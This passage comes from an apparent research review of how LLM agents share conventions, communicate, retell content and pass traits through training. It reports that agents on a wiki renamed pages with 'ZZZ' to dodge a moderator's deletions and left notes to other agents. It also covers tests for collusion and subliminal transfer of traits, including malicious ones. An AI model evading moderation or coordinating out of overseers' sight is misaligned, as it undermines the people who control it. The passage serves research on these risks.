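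Under the rule, the slope should equal one minus the sum of the two floors. The average floors give slopes of 0.91 for coined names and 0.77 for near-synonyms, both close to the measured slopes. For habits they give 0.72, but the measured slope was 0.86. The predicted and measured slopes need not match exactly, because the measured slopes come from first uses and the floors from all uses, but the rule still seems to describe habits less precisely.

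Agents followed the page more often than the feed. In the 348 first uses where most examples on the page had one form and most recent examples elsewhere had the other, agents chose the page's form 72 per cent of the time. An agent's own earlier wording also mattered. When it conflicted with the page, agents switched to the page's form 77 per cent of the time for near-synonyms, but only about half the time for coined names and habits.

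### Local agreement and the first writer

Agents mostly copied the page in front of them, so the wiki's conventions varied from page to page. One page might consistently use "R4" and another "#4". Across the 17 cases, the probability that two uses agreed was on average 0.19 higher if they were on the same page than if they were on different pages. De Marzo and colleagues simulated this by combining the page-choice model with the writing rule, and found a gap of 0.15. The simulated gap may be smaller because real agents often edited the same page several times and may have repeated their own wording, which the simulation does not include.

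Copying also favours whoever writes on the page first. With the floors from the example above, an agent that sees only "R4" writes "R4" with probability 0.96. The chance that the next ten writers all do so is 0.96 to the power of 10, or about 66 per cent. For a habit with a floor of 0.14 on each side, the chance is only about 22 per cent, because agents more often fall back on the form they would have used anyway. Newly coined terms are therefore easier to establish than new typography.

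De Marzo and colleagues regard this as a safety problem. Someone could influence such a population by writing on the right page before the next agents arrived, without access to the models or their instructions. The copying was also useful to the agents, because it gave them a common vocabulary and brought them together on a few pages where they could find help.

None of the three models includes usefulness as a factor, but some of the agents' practices clearly had a purpose. Lacsina reports that when agents realised the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began starting some page names with "ZZZ" so that those pages would come later in the queue. We cannot tell from the analyses of page choice, usernames and wording whether later agents copied this because it worked or only because they could see it.

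### What the wiki record cannot settle

Nobody logged what the agents read. De Marzo and colleagues know which page and feed were available before each edit, and they show that these predict what an agent wrote. But an agent may have ignored the feed, read only part of a long page, or read notes on other sites. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers who discovered the wiki activity, told Fortune (2026) that the agents "tried a variety of venues" and were active before and after the period in the original report.

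Edits by different agents to the same page do not by themselves show that the agents influenced each other. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents more often than chance would predict. The first version of the program found strong evidence of coordination, but only because it excluded every pair in which both edits came from the same agent. After the correction, 88.55 per cent of the pairs came from different agents, significantly less than chance would predict. Many agents had made several edits in a row, often to build long lists of links.

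This is consistent with the evidence of copying, which comes from what agents wrote on first use, not from how closely their edits followed one another. Murtuza also found that 31.6 per cent of edits contained language typical of messages to other agents, such as "relay", "urgent" or a reference to a round. The count covers the whole record, including many of the link posters that De Marzo and colleagues left out.

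Murtuza says that the people who discovered the activity were unsure whether the agents were in training or only under evaluation. If they were in training, and the notes helped them score well, training could have changed the model's weights in a way that strengthened the habit of leaving notes. Copying from the pages would then explain only part of the activity.

### When agents share at all

The wiki record also leaves out agents that read the site but wrote nothing, so it cannot show how readily agents share. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, expects agents to create their own communication systems more often as they become more capable. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested something close to this in an experiment that also counted silent agents.

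In one experiment, five copies of the same model worked at the same time, each in a private workspace. The experiment was repeated with 13 different models. Each agent had eight hidden functions, which are rules that turn six input numbers into one output. For each function, it could choose a limited number of inputs and see the outputs, then had to write a program to predict the outputs for new inputs. Its instructions mentioned only its own score. In one condition, they also included one sentence announcing a shared message board and the tools for reading and posting. The instructions did not mention other agents or ask anyone to cooperate.

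In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions, though nobody told them so, and each could make eight queries per function. By pooling their results, they could have 40 observations of each function instead of eight. A perfect prediction scored 1, and always predicting zero scored about 0.5.

| Model | Score without a board | Messages per group | Change in score with a board |
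|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.50 | 0 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.58 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.65 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.44 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.62 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.63 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
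| Grok 4.7 | 0.60 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.58 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 4.6 | −0.01 |

Luna, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus never posted. Models that scored higher when working alone tended to post more, which fits Clark's expectation, but ability was not the only factor. Opus scored about as well alone as Terra, which did post, and Argon posted about six times as many messages as Fable, although their solo scores were similar.

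Posting often brought no benefit. Only Sol, Astra and Argon gained much from the board, and Argon gained by far the most, with its score rising from .629 to .943. The score is 1/(1 + average squared error), so on a single function this improvement would mean that the error fell from about 0.59 to 0.06.

The messages suggest why. In most runs, Fable's agents found an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, when it was too late to help much. In one run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe, Astra's agents first shared results after using seven of their eight queries per function. Argon's agents started planning before they had used theirs. One asked the others to "HOLD your queries" while it tested which inputs mattered, and they then chose inputs that filled the gaps. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' close reading of a few runs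 and on labels that Astra assigned to all the messages and no person independently checked.

### Two predictions from human social learning

Research on people and other animals predicts that individuals rely more on others when learning alone is hard, and when what others know is relevant to their own problem. Eichhorn and colleagues tested both predictions with Luna, Terra, Sol, Astra and Fable. They varied how hard it was to learn alone by giving agents 4, 8, 16 or 32 queries per function, and how relevant others' knowledge was by giving the five agents 0, 4 or 8 functions in common.

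The prediction about relevance was fairly accurate. Luna never posted, and the four other models all posted more, on average, when they shared functions. The effect was statistically significant by itself only for Astra. For Sol it depended on the number of queries, and for Terra and Fable it could have been chance, because there were only ten sets of functions to compare.

With 16 queries per function, Sol's groups wrote about as many messages before first reading another agent's post when they shared all their functions (3.6) as when they shared none (3.4). After that, groups that shared all their functions wrote 31.8 messages, and groups that shared none wrote 7.7. Relevance therefore seems to have affected whether the agents kept talking more than whether they started. In one group that shared no functions, an agent replied to a proposal to pool data by reporting that the values did not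 match, then finished without posting again.

Limiting queries, which makes it harder for agents to learn alone, had mixed effects on how much they posted. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer queries, as predicted, but Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 and less with 4. All of them posted little with 32. The experiment could not isolate the effect of making it harder to learn alone, because every agent in a group had the same number of queries. An agent with only four needed more help, but the others also had less to offer. Giving agents in the same group different numbers of queries would separate these two effects.

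### A note in a shared folder

In a final experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and gave each group a shared folder that the instructions did not mention. The folder contained one file, in which a fictitious "Agent 006" asked others to post their observations so that they could look for matching functions. The agents had no messaging tools, but they could write files.

When agents had four or eight queries per function, every group of Sol or Astra agents left messages in the folder, and they wrote more when they shared functions. Terra agents wrote fewer messages, and Fable agents rarely wrote any. Some Fable agents reasoned that the request was irrelevant to their assignment or might not be trustworthy. Luna agents wrote nothing, although 149 of the 150 came across the note.

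When the note was left out and the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. The agents' instructions also helped them find the note, by telling them to explore every subdirectory and read any text files before choosing an approach. The experiment shows that some models will answer a request and build an exchange around it without messaging tools. It does not show that they would look for a channel or write the first message, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

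## What happens to content as models retell it and train on it

A label such as "R4" is short enough to copy exactly, but a story or a news report usually changes when a model retells it, and the changes can add up if the next model sees only the retold version. Researchers study this with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant receives material from the one before and passes on its own version. Developers create a slower kind of chain when they train a new model on text that an earlier model wrote.

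### The first chains with a language model

Psychologists have run transmission chains with people since the 1930s and used them to measure content biases. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the material from five such studies to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The model summarised a text, then summarised its own summary, then summarised that. They prompted it to make the story shorter and allowed it to leave things out. They ran five three-step chains for each study.

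In all five, ChatGPT favoured the same content as people. In its summaries of a story about a girl flying to Australia, it kept more of the bad events, such as a seat next to a man with a nasty cold, than of the good ones, such as a move to business class. It also mostly interpreted ambiguous details negatively, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or robbery.

The strength of the bias varied a lot. The share of content retained was higher by an estimated 6 percentage points for details that fit gender stereotypes, 12 for negative events, 32 for social information and 52 for warnings about a product's dangers.

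Unlike people, ChatGPT showed a preference for stereotypical details from the first step. In the original study of stereotypes, people early in the chain kept more of the details that went against the stereotype, and the preference for stereotypical details appeared only over the whole chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that a model's bias can come only from its training text, whereas a person's may arise in attention, memory or the act of telling. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so these chains revealed little more than a single summary would have. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also tested only one early model with one prompt.

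### A small bias over many retellings

A bias too small to notice in one retelling can still dominate a long chain. Suppose a detail has two versions, A and B, and a model retells A as B 2 per cent of the time and B as A 6 per cent of the time. If *a* is the share of chains that currently have A, the share after one more retelling is

0.98*a* + 0.06(1 − *a*) = 0.06 + 0.92*a*.

This has the same form as the rule for wording on the German wikis, with floors of 6 and 2 per cent. The share of chains with A, *a*, stops changing when as many chains switch from A to B as from B to A. This happens when 0.02*a* = 0.06(1 − *a*), so *a* = 0.75. Each retelling multiplies the distance from 75 per cent by 0.92.

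| Retellings | Share of A, starting from all B | Starting from half A | Starting from all A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 6% | 52% | 98% |
| 10 | 42% | 64% | 86% |
| 50 | 74% | 75% | 75% |

An experimenter who started with A at 50% and stopped after one retelling would see a change of two percentage points and might well dismiss it.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives the general formulas. The final share of A is the rate of switching from B to A divided by the sum of the two switching rates, and the distance from that share is multiplied by one minus that sum at each retelling. A model that made both changes a tenth as often would therefore end at the same 75 per cent, but would take about 86 retellings instead of 8 to halve the distance. Greater accuracy slows the drift, but it changes the final share only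 if it reduces one kind of error proportionally more than the other.

The 75 per cent applies to a large set of chains. Each chain keeps switching between A and B, and spends about three quarters of its time on A.

### Measuring attractors in whole texts

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for attractors, the forms towards which retelling pulls content. They gave six models 20 human-written texts and had each model rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, 50 times in a row. They ran five chains for every combination of model, task and starting text, and measured each version's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

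To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value. Suppose the line for length is

final length = 300 + 0.4 × initial length.

A text of 1,000 characters then ends at 700, one of 200 ends at 380, and one of 500 stays at 500. The attractor's position is 300/(1 − 0.4) = 500 characters, and its strength is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, where 0 means no pull and 1 means every text ends in the same place. The formula also fits the example with A and B, where the line over one retelling is 0.06 + 0.92*a*. The position is therefore 0.06/(1 − 0.92), or 75 per cent, and the strength is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

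Continuing a text produced stronger attractors than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing produced the weakest, because a model with more freedom can fall back more on its own tendencies. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost nothing. The training on human ratings that turns a raw model into a chatbot may be part of the reason, since models with this training had stronger toxicity attractors than their raw versions.

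When models were asked to take inspiration from the text they received, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic by the ninth. A developer who tested only single answers would have chosen Mistral-7B to limit toxicity, even though Llama3-8B was less toxic over a long chain.

The straight line can have only one resting point, but in chains run with the two Llama models, the positivity of the texts split into two groups. An estimated attractor may then lie between the groups, where few texts end up.

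### What newer models keep and drop

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran longer chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash, using 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. An agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 pieces of information in it. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 remained, in a message of about 50 words, and most of the loss had happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, the dates in 35 per cent and the council's 6–3 vote in 30 per cent. Percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared, with hedges having a half-life of one step.

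Missing facts behave differently from versions A and B, because an agent can't restore a figure that the previous message left out. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had the model rewrite the final message for a human reader, it recovered almost none of the missing facts. The loss nearly stopped once about nine of the 26 facts were left, presumably because a 50-word message leaves the next agent little to cut. If every fact had kept the same chance of being dropped at each step, all 26 would eventually have gone. The instruction asked for only the important parts, so much of the loss follows from the task.

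Another experiment used ten texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their certainty initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4, so the chains had made the hedged texts more certain and the confident ones less so.

When a chain of agents retold a text that set out three viewpoints on data privacy, on average fewer than one of the viewpoints survived, and only 59 per cent of the final texts still acknowledged a trade-off. The agents tended to replace different people's views with a framework of principles, though they rarely took a side. Human readers found content retold this way more credible and polished than the originals, but they remembered the facts less well.

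Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, also studied certainty and found that it mostly increased. They had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports up to five times in a row. Another model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original, and its judgments matched the human consensus better than the average individual person's did. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 per cent of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five, while the share that sounded less certain hardly grew. For the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase.

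The two studies may disagree partly because most of Belem and colleagues' sentences started below the attractor for certainty. Half of the medical ones were chosen because they contained a hedge. But even when the researchers compared equally large groups of hedged and confident sentences, most models strengthened the hedged ones more often than they weakened the confident ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini model also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific findings that were already confident. The attractor probably depends on the model, the task and the kind of text, as attractors did for the properties that Perez and colleagues measured.

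Telling models to preserve certainty helps only modestly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51 to 40 per cent. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. Larger models were not reliably better either. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 altered certainty in 75 per cent of cases and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 in 56 per cent, but the rate barely differed between the smallest and largest GPT models.

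A claim can also persist as models express less certainty about it. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received earlier generated text as input. Their output contained complete false claims more often, though the models endorsed those claims less openly. A false claim may therefore stay in circulation even when models only repeat it cautiously or attribute it to someone else.

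Pictures converge as well. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, and repeated this 100 times. They ran 700 such chains from varied prompts, and nearly all ended in one of 12 motifs, such as a stormy lighthouse or a palatial interior. The pattern held with four other models of each kind, according to *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* on the science news site Scimex. This is consistent with the similar answers that different language models give to open-ended requests. Hintze attributes the convergence largely to what people tend to photograph. In chains of up to 1,000 rounds, a picture that had been stable for hundreds of rounds sometimes switched suddenly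 to another of the generic motifs, as a single chain in the example above occasionally switches from A to B.

### What the end of a chain can reveal

An attractor may reflect what a model expects. Griffiths and Kalish analysed iterated learning, the model from research on language origins, for chains of Bayesian learners. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each possible answer before seeing evidence, and updates it using Bayes' rule. If each learner picks an answer at random in proportion to that answer's updated probability, the share of chains with a given answer converges to that answer's prior probability. The prior affects every step, whereas the original evidence enters the chain only once.

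If A and B were the possible answers of such learners, the final share of 75 per cent would mean that their prior for A was 75 per cent. This inference holds only if all the learners have the same prior, know how the previous learner's output was produced, and learn from that output alone. The chain must also be able to move from any answer to any other, and the learners must pick answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, rather than always taking the most probable one.

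The last condition matters. Suppose learners choose between two languages and give the first a prior probability of 60 per cent. Each learner hears one example. Half of all examples fit both languages equally well, and speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time. If learners pick each language in proportion to its probability after hearing the example, 60 per cent of chains end up with the first language.

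Learners who always choose the more probable language choose the first whenever the example fits both. They switch from the second language to the first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and back with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The first language therefore ends up in 0.525/0.55, or about 95 per cent, of chains. The result would be the same if the prior were 55 or 90 per cent, so we could tell from the chain which language the learners favoured but not how strongly.

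Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. They told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live, then drew a new age at random between 1 and the model's answer and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for this and several other quantities, such as the running times of films. The model's results resembled those from people, although for some tasks they could compare the two only by eye because the human results existed only as graphs.

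Researchers told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in the next 100. They then simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate and gave the model that result for the next round. Most of these chains ended near all heads or all tails, as if the model expected coins to be completely biased.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a different explanation. If a model has no expectations and repeats the proportion it saw, then after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The number of heads in the next ten flips will vary by chance around 7. Eventually all ten flips land the same way, the model predicts 100 or 0, and every later prediction in the chain is the same. This process is neutral copying in a group of ten, with drift alone producing the extreme results.

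Cui and Yu's test varies the chains' starting point. Chains that reveal a prior end with the same distribution wherever they begin, whereas if a model purely copies, 70 per cent of chains that start with 7 heads end in all heads, as do 30 per cent of those that start with 3. GPT-4o-mini followed the copying pattern. Two Claude models passed the test, and their chains centred on a fair coin. On life expectancy, all the models tested passed. Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so its coin result could still be a real prior, but copying explains it at least as well.

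The sweetener texts nearly pass the same test, since their average certainty ended within 0.6 points of one another, so drift is an unlikely cause. This does not show that 4.4 is Gemini's own level of certainty, because the instruction to share the important parts also influences where a chain ends.

### Going back to the original record

Each participant in these chains saw only the output of the one before. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much of the loss comes from that restriction. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules and a limited number of moves per attempt. A single agent made eight attempts at a world and kept its whole history. In a chain, eight agents made one attempt each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Agents that received a note of this length from the world's designer almost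 always succeeded, so the limit left enough room for the information an agent needed.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain had reached about the same level as the single agent after four attempts. Liu then let the writer of each note consult the complete record of all earlier attempts, while the next agent still received only 300 characters. For the stronger models, this recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss on the worlds where it was largest. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of a world's facts included in the notes rose from 24 to 47 per cent. The loss disappeared when every new agent received the complete record, so handing over to a different agent did no harm in itself.

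Most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries. Some rules become visible only when an agent compares several attempts, and if an earlier agent leaves a puzzling detail out of its note, no later agent can make the comparison. Telling the agents to record their evidence or keep a structured list changed little. Liu recommends rewriting a summary of unfinished work from the record each time. This should also help with ordinary retelling, because a fact that one summary omits is still in the record when the next is written.

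### Training on the output of earlier models

Similar losses can occur when each model trains on text from the one before. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the best-known study of model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. In that study, rare events in the original data disappeared when models were trained indiscriminately on generated content.

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1, fit a new curve using their mean and variance, draw 100 numbers from that curve, and repeat. Each set of numbers lies a little closer to its own mean than to the mean of the curve it was drawn from, so each new curve has, on average, 99 per cent of the variance of the last. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99 to the power of 100,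 or about 37 per cent of the original.

Rare values disappear much faster than that. On the original curve, about one number in 370 lies more than 3 away from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37 per cent, only about one in 1.4 million does, if the mean has stayed in place. This happens because most samples of 100 contain no rare values, and the next curve depends only on the sample.

Dividing the sum of squares by 99 instead of 100 corrects the 1 per cent error but doesn't prevent collapse. The average variance across many chains stays at 1 because a few chains grow very wide, but the typical chain's variance still shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation.

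Developers need not throw the original data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes accumulating real and synthetic data. In the bell-curve example, suppose each generation adds its 100 numbers to all the earlier ones and fits the next curve to the whole pool. The first fit loses 1 per cent of the variance, the second a quarter of 1 per cent, the third a ninth of 1 per cent, and so on. The total expected loss never exceeds about 1.6 per cent.

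Training on a pool that keeps growing takes more and more computing, so developers may prefer a training set of fixed size. Including some real data helps in that case too. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each generation are fresh draws from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 95 per cent of its original value. With one fresh number, it settles at about two thirds. The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse occurs when synthetic data replaces all the real data, but it also concludes that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome.

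Collapse is harder to avoid with neural networks than with bell curves, because training adds errors of its own. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, on simple artificial data. The model's output stayed stable when 90 per cent of the data in each round was fresh, but when only 10 per cent was, errors accumulated and the model collapsed, its output gradually spreading out rather than narrowing.

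In 2026 researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

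Part of the disagreement is about the definition of collapse. Some papers define it as a decline that continues until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as performance significantly worse than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. The bell curve with one fresh number in 100 levels off at two thirds of its original variance, so it collapses only by the second definition.

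Total replacement of human text with synthetic text gives the clearest result, but it is the least realistic case for language models, whose developers mix the two. The same paper notes that synthetic data is central to developing these models and has helped them improve. A more practical worry is that rare facts and styles gradually become rarer in the mix. Developers can reduce this risk by filtering out generated text, but that gets harder as generated text becomes harder to tell from human writing.

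### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training can also transmit a trait that no reader would find in the data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the design described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), an experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and has it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model then trains on the sequences, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives an answer like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

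Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models having started with the same weights. A change that makes a model like cats also slightly alters which numbers it tends to write. When a model that started with the same weights trains to reproduce those numbers, its weights shift in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did, so it also comes to like cats. In a model with different starting weights, a different change could produce the same numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues' attempts at transfer between independently initialised models failed, which supported this explanation.

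Later studies have looked for the signal in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a link between particular words and numbers. In one model, raising the probability of "owl" also raised the probability of "087", and putting "087" in the prompt could make the model favour owls. Only a few tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sequence seem to matter. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) analysed 7,288 sequences from a teacher that preferred owls and compared each token's probability with and without the preference. On average, five tokens accounted for 67 per cent of the total difference in a sequence. For 7,404 sequences from a teacher that tended to give malicious responses, the figure was 71 per cent.

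*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data removes such a signal. Retelling may therefore block this kind of transmission, even though it preserves the main content of a text.

The shared starting point now looks less essential than it did in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* still treats it as a requirement, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, which appeared two months later, found transfer without shared initial weights, training data, size or architecture. In some of its experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain far more information than a list of numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites another study in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language. That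 study suggests that most of the early attempts may have failed because they used numbers. A shared starting point probably isn't necessary for transfer but makes it easier, especially when the student learns only from numbers.

Researchers also dispute how far the effect extends to ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results with GPT models.

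When the effect does occur, it can last through more than one round of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed chains in which each student became the next teacher, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to express a trait related to the teacher's, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's trait can miss part of what the student has learned.

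## How groups of agents settle on shared words and conventions

A convention is one of several workable options that each member of a group uses because the others do. The usernames and round labels that De Marzo and colleagues studied on the German wikis were conventions, and the labels varied from page to page. A larger group can agree on a single option even if nobody chooses it for the group and no member can see what the whole group is doing.

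### The naming game

Researchers usually study this process with a model called the naming game, which grew out of work by Luc Steels in 1995. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006) gave the game its standard form. They compared the process to the arrival of words such as "blogosphere" and "ginormous", which compete with rivals before almost everyone adopts them quite suddenly.

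Each simulated agent keeps a list of words for one object, and every list starts empty. The game then repeats four steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer has the word too, the game counts as a success, and both agents delete every other word.
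4. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the game counts as a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

Here is one way a group of four agents could reach agreement:

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | zop | Failure | zop | zop | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | mik | Failure | zop | zop | mik | mik |
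| 3 | B to C | zop | Failure | zop | zop | mik, zop | mik |
| 4 | D to A | mik | Failure | zop, mik | zop | mik, zop | mik |
| 5 | C to A | zop | Success | zop | zop | zop | mik |
| 6 | A to D | zop | Failure | zop | zop | zop | mik, zop |
| 7 | B to D | zop | Success | zop | zop | zop | zop |

After game 7, every agent has the same single word, so nothing can change. The outcome depended on luck. In game 5, C had two words and was equally likely to say "mik". If it had, A and C would both have dropped "zop", leaving B as the only agent that still used it.

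Large groups go through the same phases. Agents first invent many words, the words then spread and compete, and finally one replaces the others. In the 2006 study, the change from disagreement to agreement became sharper as the group grew.

Damon Centola and Baronchelli tried the game with people in 2015, in an experiment that Baronchelli (2026) describes in a blog post. Participants named a face in pairs and earned a reward if they chose the same name. They saw their partner's choice but not what the rest of the group chose. When anyone could meet anyone, one name spread until everybody used it. When participants could meet only a few others, different names could survive in different parts of the network, much as labels did on different wiki pages.

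### Language models play the game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used language models in place of people. The standard group had 24 agents running on the same model, with ten letters to choose from as names. In each game, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

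Before choosing, an agent saw a record of its last five games, including both players' letters and the points. Its prompt set the goal of maximising its own points and did not mention a group, so agents had no reason to aim for general agreement.

Groups running on each of the four models tested agreed on a single letter. Those running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by the 15th round, while those running on the older Llama 2 took longer. In a later paper, the researchers define the number of games in a round as equal to the number of agents. If that definition applies here, each agent had played about 30 games by the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

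When agents could choose from all 26 letters, the groups consistently settled on "A". Individual agents overwhelmingly chose "A" in their first game, before they had any record of other agents' choices, so this agreement is weak evidence of any effect of interaction. With the ten-letter list, which left out "A", two of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, had no detectable preference at the start, but their groups still settled on some letters more often than others.

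### Where the group's bias comes from

To find the source of this bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference in its first game, but groups of each model favoured one of the letters. Llama 3.1 agents, for example, chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in the first game. After one game, agents that had succeeded kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and those that had failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time.

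If agents always followed this rule and ignored everything before the last game, the group could never agree. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, both fail and both switch, which still leaves one Q and one M. Agreement therefore has to come from exceptions to the rule and from how agents respond to longer histories.

Llama 3.1 favoured M in those longer histories. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third game, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time. This made M more likely to earn points, so more agents kept it.

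Baronchelli describes the result as a bias that was absent from the group's individual members. This is true of agents with an empty memory, but the model's responses to certain histories, which normally arise only through play, already favoured M. A tester could find this bias in a single agent by supplying made-up records of past games.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual outcome. They also argued that agreement is trivial if agents repeat whatever worked last time. Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that repeating the first success would prevent general agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters. When they asked several models whether the prompt described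 a single opponent or a whole population, the models always answered that it described a single opponent.

The reply is persuasive about which letter wins, since no text in the training data could specify that. The models may well have learned from that data that it is sensible to stick with a successful choice. That would help explain how agents coordinate in pairs, but the group's choice would still depend on the games its members played.

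### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held on to a convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful games using one letter, then introduced agents that always played the other letter. The whole group adopted the new letter if the number of these committed agents was above a critical level, and otherwise ended up in a mixed state.

A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 to 67 per cent for Llama 2. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents, so a single stubborn agent was enough.

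These two figures are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three games instead of five, so the new letter could fill their memories sooner. For the other models, the researchers counted a change only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

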